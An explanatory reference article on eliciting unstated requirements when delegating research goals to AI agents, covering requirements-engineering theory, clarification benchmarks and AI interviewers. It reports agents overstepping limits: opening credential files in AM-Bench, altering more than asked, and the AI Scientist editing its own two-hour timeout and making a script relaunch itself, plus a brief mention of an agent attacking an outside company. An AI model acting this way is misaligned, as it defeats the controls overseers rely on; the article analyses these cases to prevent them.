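# Eliciting unstated requirements when delegating open-ended research goals to AI agents

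## What an unstated requirement is, and how engineers look for one

Requirements engineering is the work of finding, analysing, writing down and checking what a system must achieve and for whom. Engineers were already blaming poor requirements for late, costly and useless software in the 1970s, and by the 1990s, as van Lamsweerde recounts in *From Worlds to Machines*, the subject had its own conferences and journals. An unstated requirement is a condition that someone wants the work to meet but has left out of the instructions. All instructions have such gaps. A colleague fills most of them from shared background or by asking. People now also give whole research goals to AI agents, which plan and run the work themselves, and how the gaps get filled in that case is much less certain.

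A researcher might ask such an agent to "find out how language models represent personas". A persona is a character or manner that a chat model takes on, such as the polite assistant or a pirate. The researcher has not said which models to study, or whether to study the personas users ask for or the one the developer trained in. "Represent" could mean only that some pattern in the model's internal numbers occurs with the persona, or it could also require that changing the pattern changes the persona. The researcher has not given a budget, a deadline or a standard for what counts as an answer. Nor has the researcher said who will read the result, although a two-page memo for a colleague and a conference paper are quite different pieces of work. The researcher probably also has unstated views on whether the agent may use outside services, whether a null result is worth writing up, and which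 of last year's papers are too unreliable to build on.

A minute's thought would fill some of these gaps. Others would stump the researcher.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Much of the field's basic vocabulary comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They separate the machine, which is whatever the engineers are going to build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. Looking back at the paper, Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" that matters where requirements are concerned. To build the machine, engineers need a specification, which states what the machine should do with the inputs it can sense and the outputs it can control. The specification is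 connected to the requirement by domain assumptions, which are beliefs about how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does.

Zave and Jackson write R for the requirements, S for the specification and K for the domain knowledge. Their central condition is

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes five conditions under which requirements engineering counts as finished, and this proof is one of them. The customer must also have accepted R, both item by item and as a complete account of what they want. Someone must have checked each statement in K against the world. S must refer only to things that the machine shares with its environment. Finally, K and S must not contradict each other, because in classical logic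 a contradiction proves everything, so a specification that contradicted the facts would "satisfy" any requirement.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody has pressed the button. The control program can't move the car directly, but it can switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor. The specification therefore depends on facts about the equipment: the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting, the sensor at a floor comes on once the car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Given these facts, the specification can be very short: run the motor upwards, wait for the sensor, and switch the motor off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

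Suppose, as an addition to Jackson's example, that the brake wears until the car coasts for 14 inches. The program still waits for the sensor and cuts the motor at the right instant, but the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips on the way out. The program still satisfies S, but R fails because one line of K has become false. Testing the program against its specification would not find the fault.

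False assumptions may have contributed to real failures. Van Lamsweerde cites an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, but a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. Engineers look for such assumptions through obstacle analysis, in which they suppose an assumption is false and ask what could make it so.

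The persona request has the same structure, though this comparison is the report's own analysis. Suppose the researcher tightens the request into a specification that an agent can meet, asking for a classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, that tells a pirate persona from a lawyer persona with 95% accuracy on fresh prompts. The researcher actually wants to know what inside the model produces the persona. Getting from the specification to that goal requires assuming that the model uses any pattern a classifier can read. If the pirate prompts contain more words about ships, the classifier may have learned to detect talk of ships. The agent would then truthfully report 95% accuracy, and the researcher would learn nothing new about personas. A list of the researcher's wishes would not have caught this either, because the missing item was a belief about language models.

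Unclear terms also cause trouble. Jackson wants every basic term in a requirement to have a "designation", a rule by which people can recognise the thing in the world. He points to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Everyday nouns are often less clear than they look. An airline system seems to need the term "flight", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight at once. "Persona" would have the same problem. It is unclear whether a model's default tone is a persona, or whether a model that answers as a pirate in both French and English has one persona or two. An agent will decide such points without telling anyone, by the way it builds its dataset.

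### Qualities, stakeholders and the requirements cycle

Engineers distinguish functional requirements, the things a system must do, from non-functional ones, the qualities it must have. "Compare at least three models" is a functional requirement. Non-functional requirements might be that the report is clear, the experiments are cheap and the results are reproducible. The distinction is not always sharp. Jackson readily counts a monthly report of outstanding debts as functional, but is unsure about an operator interface that "must be easy to learn".

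Jureta explains why qualities fit badly into K, S ⊢ R. Each specification either meets the condition or doesn't, and all that meet it count as equally good. But when a customer wants something as clear or as cheap as possible, the engineer has to compare specifications to find the best one. Jureta concludes that problems with non-functional requirements are not a special case of the Zave and Jackson problem. Someone reading an agent's report can quickly count the models, but to judge whether the report is clear enough, they need either a threshold agreed in advance or another report to compare it with. Goals like this, with no sharp line between met and unmet, are called softgoals.

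Requirements can also come from people other than the one who wrote the request. A stakeholder is anyone who sets the goal, uses the result or is affected by it. For the persona request, that includes the person who wrote it, the colleague who will build on the findings, and whoever pays for the computing. The colleague wants released code and careful controls, while whoever pays wants the work to stop at some point. Both might be unhappy with a result that delights the person who wrote the request.

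SWEBOK's *Chapter 1*, the requirements chapter of a general guide to software engineering, divides the usual cycle of work into elicitation, analysis, specification and validation. In elicitation, engineers draw requirements out of people through interviews, observation, examples or prototypes. In analysis, they look for conflicts and gaps, and negotiate. In specification, they write the requirements down. In validation, they ask the stakeholders whether the written statement is what they want. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, separates validation from verification, which people often confuse with it. Verification means checking whether the program meets its specification, and whether the specification secures the stated requirements if the stated assumptions hold. Validation means checking whether anyone has missed a requirement or misunderstood the domain. A checker with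 a precise enough specification could automate much of verification, but validation needs people who know what they want, or can at least tell when they have not got it.

Easterbrook also acknowledges that the cycle never ends. Describing a problem separately from its solution is good practice, but he thinks it is rarely possible in full, because trying to build something changes what people want from it. A team can justify a long, formal specification for a large safety-critical system, but for many other projects the analysis would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Someone giving a research question to an agent that works for a few dollars is often in that position, and may do well to send a vague request and see what comes back. That reasoning fails when a wrong result is expensive or hard to recognise.

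### Knowledge that people hold and do not pass on

Stakeholders cannot state all their requirements, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason: "we know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is called tacit. For example, an experienced researcher may see at a glance that an experiment is weak but need an afternoon to explain why. Zappavigna (2007), in a doctoral thesis on interviewing, thinks Polanyi's remark underestimates language. Her hypothesis is that people do articulate tacit knowledge in the grammar of their speech, without noticing, so an interviewer who attends to the grammar can unpack it. If she is right, people who cannot state a requirement on their own can often do so with help.

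Requirements engineers use "tacit knowledge" more loosely than Polanyi did. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi use it for anything a customer knows but does not pass to the analyst, for whatever reason. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page conference paper, gives four reasons. People may withhold something deliberately because they see an advantage in it, leave it out by accident because they don't realise it matters, try to explain it and fail, or not know that they know it. Polanyi's point applies to people who try to explain and fail, and probably to those who are unaware of what they know, but not to those who withhold something or forget it. A plain question works when someone forgot to mention something but does little when they can't explain it, so grouping the four cases together is unhelpful for choosing a remedy.

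Tacit knowledge can be useful because it spares people from making everything "tediously and painstakingly explicit", as Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in a 2013 chapter, *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*. But this only works if people share an understanding of what stays unsaid. Gervasi and colleagues call knowledge accessible to a person who can call on it in reasoning or acting, expressible if words exist for it, articulated once somebody has said it, and relevant if it bears on the system. Knowledge can be articulated and still not be accessible to the person who needs it. In one of the 34 practice interviews that Ferrari and colleagues held, the customer, an art historian, said that he attributed paintings by the "connoisseurship method", a term the analyst had never heard.

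Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, pair those four properties with a second classification based on who knows what. A known known is shared openly between the engineer and the stakeholder. A known unknown is a gap the engineer knows about and can investigate. An unknown known is something the stakeholder knows but the engineer doesn't suspect. Neither of them is aware of an unknown unknown. Sutcliffe and Sawyer then rate the standard techniques against the three classes that contain a gap. Known unknowns mostly require a good plan, whichever technique is used. For unknown knowns, they recommend open-ended questions and otherwise rely on chance discoveries while watching people work or talking through scenarios. They give workshops and prototypes "limited potential" for both unknown knowns and unknown unknowns, and see no simple solution for the latter.

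Easterbrook has a much higher opinion of prototypes. He says users who see an early version tend to come up with many new wishes. Both sides rely on experienced judgment and offer no measurements. But Sutcliffe and Sawyer also note that what a prototype can reveal depends on how many variations the designers build, and in 2013 each variation took a team days or weeks. An agent that can produce ten different drafts of a study overnight greatly reduces that time, which is a reason to favor Easterbrook's view when working with research agents.

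### Four kinds of unstated requirement

These distinctions suggest dividing unstated requirements into four kinds, which are used throughout the later cases. The division and the examples are original to this reference, and the examples all come from the persona request.

| Kind | Where the stakeholder stands | Example | What tends to bring it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Knows it and could state it, but did not | Use only models with public weights, and spend less than $500 | A direct question, or a checklist |
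| Tacit | Relies on it but cannot readily put it into words | A sense that some experiments are too easy to convince anyone | Watching the person judge real examples and asking about each verdict |
| Emergent | Recognises it only on seeing a result that breaks it | A catalogue of 4,000 internal features arrives, and the researcher discovers a wish for an account short enough to remember | Early drafts and prototypes |
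| Unsettled | Has no settled view, and neither has anyone else | What it would take for a model to "have" a persona at all | No elicitation method by itself; argument and further research |

In Gervasi and colleagues' terms, an omitted requirement is accessible to the stakeholder and expressible, but has not been articulated. A tacit requirement is not expressible. An emergent requirement is not accessible even to the stakeholder until something prompts it. An unsettled requirement has no obvious place in their scheme, which covers knowledge that somebody holds. It also differs from an unknown unknown, because everybody in a field may know that a question is open.

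Tacit and emergent requirements look alike because in both cases the researcher sees a result and objects. The researcher's earlier judgments show which kind it is. If the researcher has been rejecting long catalogues for years, the requirement was tacit, and an agent could have learned it from old reviews and comments. If not, it was emergent, and only a draft could have prompted the objection. A requirement can also change from one kind to another. After receiving 4,000 features, the researcher can write "keep it short" in the next request, and if they forget to, it becomes an omitted requirement.

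The kind of unstated requirement also matters for K, S ⊢ R, because Zave and Jackson's first condition requires a set R "expressing all the customer's desires". For omitted and tacit requirements, such a set exists in principle, and the task is to write it down. For emergent requirements, R keeps growing as the work proceeds. When a requirement is unsettled, there is nothing yet to put in R. A more careful specification cannot make up for that, and it can even do harm by replacing an open question with a precise one that nobody meant to ask.

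### When the builder is a research agent

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which a language model makes the central decisions about what to do next toward a goal. A research agent searches the literature, writes and runs code, reads the output, decides on the next experiment and writes up the results, over hours or days and with little or no human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each, another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous work, and a third that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and cut the claims it could not support. The survey found that agents were strongest on structured work that something outside the agent can check, and that their performance dropped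 sharply on open-ended tasks that call for novelty, scientific judgment or implicit domain knowledge. Such tasks also have the most unstated requirements.

A human assistant given the persona request would not have worked for 228 hours without checking in. The assistant would have asked on the first day which models to use, shown a plot on the third, and seen the supervisor frown at it. These moments are informal requirements engineering: the question uncovers an omitted requirement, the frown reveals a tacit one, and the plot serves as a prototype. A three-month project with weekly meetings might include a dozen planned moments like these and many more unplanned ones. Handing over the whole goal removes nearly all of them. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue similarly that experienced developers question contradictory requirements and ask for clarification,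 whereas an AI system may build a plausible program despite the contradiction. They call one result "specification overfitting", where software closely fits the written specification but misses the problem behind it.

They offer an argument without an experiment, and they go too far when they treat the failure to negotiate as a fixed property of language models. An agent can ask questions if its instructions allow it and somebody is there to answer. Often nobody is, because people delegate so that they can do something else or sleep. Even a conscientious supervisor could not read and respond to a paper every 2.3 hours. So the person has to bring out the requirements before the run starts or have the agent stop at chosen points to show its work. Little research exists to guide either choice. Ge and colleagues sorted 355 papers on building agent software into five stages of development, and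 requirements engineering had the smallest share of the contributions, while testing had the largest. Their survey covers requirements for the agent itself rather than the requests that users type into a finished agent.

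## Tasks with a goal, a fact or a limit removed: the AM-Bench experiment

A request to an agent can leave out what the result should be, the facts needed to produce it, or the limits on how the agent may produce it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed each of these in turn from 48 tasks. Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish. Without the facts, they searched much more and still usually failed. Without a clear limit, they finished about as often as they did with the full request, but most of them broke the limit along the way.

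### Seven versions of each task

The tasks are short office and computing jobs, such as finding a meeting time, transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a complete version that gives the goal, the context and the constraints. It also has six variants, in each of which one of these three is either missing or ambiguous enough to have several reasonable readings.

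In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the prompt contains only the file's location and some rules about what not to open. For a sales report, the researchers removed context by dropping the instructions on which data to trust and how to submit the result. For a scheduling task, they removed a constraint by dropping a ban on opening certain protected profiles and "validation packets", which contain credentials.

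Huang and colleagues ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage what a model sees and carry out its actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs, and limited each run to five minutes.

The researchers scored every run against the complete version of the task, even if the agent had seen an incomplete one. A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent broke none of the limits, including any that the researchers had withheld. A run succeeds if it is both completed and compliant. The number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, gives a rough idea of what a run costs.

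| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Tokens (thousands) | Asked for clarification | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% | 34.4% |
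| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. In some of those runs, the agent sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, which counts as not completing the task. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and added about 66,600 tokens per run, probably because agents had to find and compare several possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more runs than with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

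That zero exaggerates the effect of forgetting to mention a rule, because in the scheduling task the researchers also rewrote the descriptions of the restricted tools to sound harmless and told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". A careful human assistant might well have opened the packet too. Compliance was still only 46.6% in the ambiguous version, which is a somewhat fairer test because it keeps a general ban on clearly secret material, although its tool descriptions also make the packet sound necessary.

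### What asking could have recovered

The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues compared each run in which the agent asked something with the three runs in which the same model and harness did the same task from complete instructions. Their formula for the estimated success of a run is

(1 − C)J + CF

C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the three matching runs with complete instructions.

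Suppose an agent gets a file with no goal, asks what to do with it, and stops. Then C = 1 and J = 0. If the same agent succeeded in two of its three runs with complete instructions, F is 2/3, and the score for the run with no goal rises from 0 to 2/3. If the agent had guessed wrongly without asking, C would be 0 and the score would stay at 0.

At the published rates, 125 of every 1,000 runs with a missing goal succeed and 318 include a question. About 303 of those 318 fail, and the matching complete runs succeed 80.3% of the time, so answers would turn about 243 of the failures into successes. The formula also subtracts about 3 successes, because some agents that asked succeeded anyway and have a matching score below 1. The total is about 365, or 36.6% before rounding.

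Out of 1,000 runs with a missing constraint, none succeed and only 49 include a question. The matching runs succeed 64.8% of the time, so answers would turn about 32 of the 49 into successes. The questions were therefore nearly as valuable as in the other case, but agents asked very few. If every agent had asked, the formula would have given both versions a success rate of 76.5%, the same as with complete instructions.

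The estimate assumes that the user's answer restores everything the researchers removed, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also leaves out any damage the agent does before asking, so an agent that opens the forbidden packet and then asks about it gets full credit.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six variants, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers can apparently change this rate without changing the model.

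*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) did give agents answers. It used 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test for programming agents built from real GitHub reports. A language model shortened each report, removing much of the detail. Agents worked from the complete report, the short report alone, or the short report plus a simulated user who had read the complete one and would answer questions. In the last setting, agents were required to ask questions. Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% relative to the short report alone, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the performance it had with complete reports.

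Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and checked whether agents asked about the short reports but not about the complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89% of the time when its instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, and 74% of the time under milder instructions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it scored 50%, the same as chance. These models are old by now, but the newer ones in AM-Bench also asked in fewer than a third of runs when the request contained no goal.

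The short reports mainly left out error messages and pieces of code. A bug is harder to fix without them, so an agent has some reason to notice that they are missing. In AM-Bench's terms, Ambig-SWE mostly tests how agents handle missing goals and context, and it doesn't show whether they would ask about a missing limit.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Decision theory offers a simple test. Let p be the probability that the agent has misread what the user wants, L the loss if it goes ahead on the wrong reading, and c the cost of a question, including the time of the person who answers. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

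p × L > c

In the persona request from the previous section, suppose the agent plans to study the personas that users ask for, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the researcher meant the one the developer trained in. A wrong guess would waste $200 of computing, and an interruption costs the researcher about $10 of time. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × $200 = $60, which is more than the $10 interruption, so the agent should ask. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $6, and the agent should proceed without asking.

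*Value of Information* (2026) has a general version for agents with many possible readings of a request and many possible questions. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and calculates the expected value of its best action. For each possible answer to a question, it updates those probabilities and recalculates the expected value of its best action. The question's value is the average of these recalculated values, minus the value of acting now. If no question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it, the agent acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same rule, but estimates the two values from a handful of questions and actions that the model proposes.

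Suppose the researcher has promised a partner never to send unpublished model outputs to outside companies, but forgets to tell the agent. The agent wants to have an outside service label 50,000 outputs. If it has never considered that such a promise might exist, p is 0, so p × L is 0 whether breaking the promise would cost $200 or $2 million. The general version fails in the same way, because every answer the agent can foresee leaves its best action unchanged, so the question looks worthless. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the agent's probabilities, and the researcher, who knows about the promise, would have set p to 1.

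This extension of the calculation is original to this reference, but it would explain why agents in AM-Bench asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints. An agent without a goal can't tell what to do next, so it has to consider what the user might have meant, whereas an agent missing a constraint still has an obvious next step and nothing prompts it to ask. Huang and colleagues warn developers not to assume that an agent is allowed to take a step just because it is able to.

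An agent could set aside a small probability for limits it hasn't thought of. It could then ask only a very general question, such as whether there is anything it should avoid using or changing. Asking this once at the start is quite useful, because it may remind the user of a requirement they left out. Developers could also make agents stop before certain actions, such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere, however confident the agent is.

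People stop reading permission requests when agents are required to make them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. The paper's own experiment suggests that agents also give too little weight to the damage a mistake could cause. It used 2,208 versions of 69 routine jobs in running software systems, varying how clearly the instruction gave the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. Raising the possible damage barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

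The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied agents with missing information at fixed points during long tasks, over more than 6,000 runs. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while information about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. In a further 300 sessions, agents decided for themselves when to ask. No model asked within the best period, and one asked far too often. The size of c can also vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person, so each question uses attention that another agent may need more. Such an agent may do better to search for the answer itself first, or to continue with other work while it waits.

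### Finding a limit by looking

Searching works if the limit has left a trace the agent can find. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks in which agents couldn't ask questions but could inspect the phone. In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. In stereo, each person would hear only one channel, so the agent should switch the sound to mono. It should also centre the volume balance, which is set far to one side. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can find both by inspecting the phone.

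Other tasks involve unstated limits. For example, a user who asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't mean the ones with no backup. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which agents had met some of the requirements, and found that a common fault was changing things before looking around.

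The 48.3% comes from tasks that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised until a model failed, and they threw out any that all the models they tried could pass, so it doesn't estimate how agents handle everyday requests. The more useful finding is that agents often miss limits they could have discovered. The missing-constraint tasks in AM-Bench can't show this, because the warnings were also removed from the tool descriptions. An agent could discover the researcher's promise to a partner if it were in a project folder the agent can read, but not if it were only in the researcher's memory.

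### Goals and their obstacles

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the limits first, then the result they want, and finally where to find the inputs. They haven't tested this advice, and it helps only if users can think of the limits. Goal-oriented requirements engineering has a procedure for identifying them. One well-known version is KAOS, which van Lamsweerde and others have developed since the early 1990s.

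A goal in KAOS is something that the whole system, including its people, should achieve. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde recommends finding unmentioned goals by asking "how" and "why" about the stated ones. Asking how to achieve a goal produces subgoals, which together should be enough to achieve it. Asking why somebody wants it leads to a broader goal, which may have other subgoals that everyone has overlooked. The engineer keeps dividing goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each. A goal assigned to the new software is a requirement, while a goal assigned to anybody or anything else is an assumption, because the software can't enforce it.

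KAOS also separates goals to achieve something from goals to maintain or avoid something. A ban on opening credentials is an avoid goal. Someone thinking about the result they want will easily list the achieve goals and forget the maintain and avoid goals.

First drafts of goals also tend to be too optimistic. To correct this, van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, negate each goal and look for conditions, which they call obstacles, that could bring the negation about. In one of their examples, a system for a scientific journal has the goal that reviewers return their reviews within four weeks. The negation is that a review is not back by then, which could happen because the reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, the request got lost, or the author sent a file that won't open. For each obstacle, the engineers can then weaken the goal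 (for instance, by allowing six weeks), add a new one (such as sending a reminder after three), or give the job to somebody else.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* that requirements are often missing because people failed to anticipate what could go wrong. This procedure is meant to fill that gap, and engineers still use it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies it to software that detects pedestrians, where the obstacles include bad weather and a pedestrian who is too small, as a child might be. Bad weather challenges an assumption about visibility, and the size obstacle is a reason to add children to the training data.

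*4D-ARE* (2026) objects that these methods suit software that behaves the same way every time. It argues that they treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas a language-model agent needs rules from the beginning about what it must not do. That is a reasonable criticism of how engineers have used obstacle analysis, but the procedure itself can produce such rules by turning each serious obstacle the agent could cause into a prohibition.

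A more basic weakness is that the procedure needs a goal to negate. In the AM-Bench scheduling task, someone could list many ways of failing to find three meeting slots without ever considering credentials. KAOS helps a little because it includes general categories of goal, such as safety, security and accuracy, and the engineer can check whether the task involves any of them. Such a list may be enough to find an omitted requirement.

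### The AI Scientist's time limit

The AI Scientist is a research agent that Sakana AI and two universities built in 2024. It proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran code to test them, and wrote up the results, producing hundreds of papers in a week. Its developers ran the code in a controlled environment and limited each experiment to two hours. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes their account of two runs. In one, the experiment ran out of time, and the agent edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In the other, it added a command that made the script start itself again, and the script kept launching copies until it crashed.

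The developers had put the two-hour limit in the code, where the agent could read it and, as it turned out, change it. They had not told the agent to leave the limit alone. This counts as an omitted requirement because any of them could have stated it in a sentence. From the agent's perspective, the timeout made experiments fail, much like a bug, and fixing such problems was its job.

This application of goal and obstacle analysis to the case is original. The goal is for the agent to test many ideas on a fixed amount of computing. Asking how to achieve this leads to the subgoal that no experiment should run for more than two hours. The negation of this subgoal is that some experiment runs for longer, which could happen in at least three ways: the timer could fail, somebody could change it, or an experiment could start another process that the timer doesn't cover. The AI Scientist changed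 the timer, and its self-launching script came close to the third. Both were fairly easy to foresee, because the system was designed to let an agent edit and run code.

Each obstacle leads to a constraint. The timer should run in a separate program that the agent can't edit, and it should count every process that an experiment starts. The developers could also weaken the goal by letting the agent request more time when it has a good reason. Enforcing the limit is safer than only stating it, because agents sometimes ignore instructions. Stating it still helps, because an agent that knows the limit is fixed can plan a smaller experiment.

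Asking why the developers set a two-hour limit provides information that the obstacles don't. If they chose it to control costs, they might have been happy to give a promising experiment four hours and take the time from a less promising one. If they wanted to compare ideas on equal terms, a four-hour run would have made the comparison unfair. The agent could not have worked out the reason from the number in the code.

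Dharna and colleagues give an older example from physics, in which experts took the unstated limit for granted. Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score, to control the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The program surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do that again, so the team took those coils out of the program's control and retrained it. It still succeeded. A human engineer would never have used the coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. Negating the goal "the reactor stays undamaged" would have been a good way to find the problem, but only if someone had written down such an obvious goal.

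The AI Scientist's developers thought its attempts were easy to spot and fix, and the worst result was a crash. Later agents have done more serious things, such as attacking an outside company during a security evaluation in July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR.

### From five-minute tasks to open-ended research

All three benchmarks depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In AM-Bench and Ambig-SWE, the researchers removed parts of complete instructions, and in *Implicit Intelligence*, they wrote the hidden requirements themselves. Each missing piece was therefore an omitted requirement, or close to one, that the agent could have learned by asking the right person a single question. The benchmarks contain no tacit or unsettled requirements. A researcher with a half-formed question has no equivalent of the complete report that the simulated user had in Ambig-SWE.

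The formula (1 − C)J + CF has the same problem. F is the agent's success rate with complete instructions, which nobody can write for an open-ended goal. The advice to settle the goal in the first 10% of the work also assumes that the user can settle it by then. The agent can't elicit an emergent requirement, such as the researcher's wish for a short account, by asking early, however well it phrases the question.

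An agent that works for days has more chances to come across a limit in somebody's files, and it can show intermediate results, which a five-minute task hardly allows. But it can also do a lot of work based on a wrong guess before anyone checks it.

In research, too, agents are probably more likely to ask about a gap that stops the work than one that doesn't. Agents in AM-Bench asked about missing goals in 31.8% of runs, because a file name with no request leaves nothing to do. When the goal was ambiguous, they asked in only 13.2%, since they could pick a reading and carry on. Research goals are nearly always ambiguous. An agent told to "find out how language models represent personas" can start at once on any of a dozen readings, and may write a whole paper without reaching a point where it needs to ask.

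## AI interviewers that ask people what they want

An agent can interview the researcher before starting work, even if it could start without asking anything. Requirements engineers most often use interviews to find out what customers want, and in 2026 several teams tested how well AI conducts them. Without guidance, models missed most of what simulated customers wanted and rarely asked how the product should look. Giving a model a list of topics to raise fixed much of this.

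### What a skilled interviewer does

*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) takes its rules from earlier research: questions should be short, open and asked one at a time, and they should not be leading or contain jargon. "Why do you want to compare three models?" is better than "You want three models so that the result is robust, right?", because a busy researcher will simply say yes to the second.

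Laddering is a follow-up technique in which the interviewer keeps asking about the reasons for an answer until the goal behind it comes out. In an example from *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026), a user complains that a table on a health dashboard doesn't show the right data. Further questions lead to a concrete requirement (add height, weight and body mass index) and then to the reason for it, which is to meet the care targets that billing depends on. The interviewer can ask "why" and "how" in turn, as in KAOS.

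Suppose the researcher who made the persona request wants to compare three models. The interviewer asks why, and the researcher says a result from one model might be a fluke. The interviewer then asks how different the models need to be, and they agree that two models from different companies would be more convincing than three versions of the same one. Asking for three models was a poor way to reach the researcher's goal of checking that the result wasn't a fluke.

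Laddering has a reasonable record with human interviewers. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994), in *Laddering*, found it the most productive of four techniques for drawing out knowledge about medical diagnosis. But it works best on people who can give reasons. When someone gets stuck, the interviewer can ask how they would feel without the thing they asked for, which is one of several variants in *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016).

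The repertory grid is useful for people who can judge examples but can't explain their standards. The interviewer shows three examples and asks how two are alike but differ from the third. The answer gives a dimension, such as "easy to use" versus "hard to use". After several rounds with different sets of three, the person rates every example on every dimension, usually on a seven- or nine-point scale, as *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes. The dimensions come from the person, so the interviewer doesn't have to guess them. If a dimension is vague, such as "ugly" versus "beautiful", the interviewer can ask why one example seems more beautiful. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020) recommends stopping once three comparisons in a row have produced nothing new.

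A skilled interviewer also pays attention to moments of confusion. Ferrari and colleagues studied these in their 34 practice interviews, in which the same analyst questioned 11 experts from fields such as medicine and art history and 7 software engineers about products they would like to have. The analyst noted 232 remarks that he couldn't understand or had at first misunderstood. One customer wanted an app that showed how long the next bus would take and where it was. The analyst couldn't see why anyone would need the location. When he asked, the customer explained for the first time that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in heavy traffic he would travel some other way.

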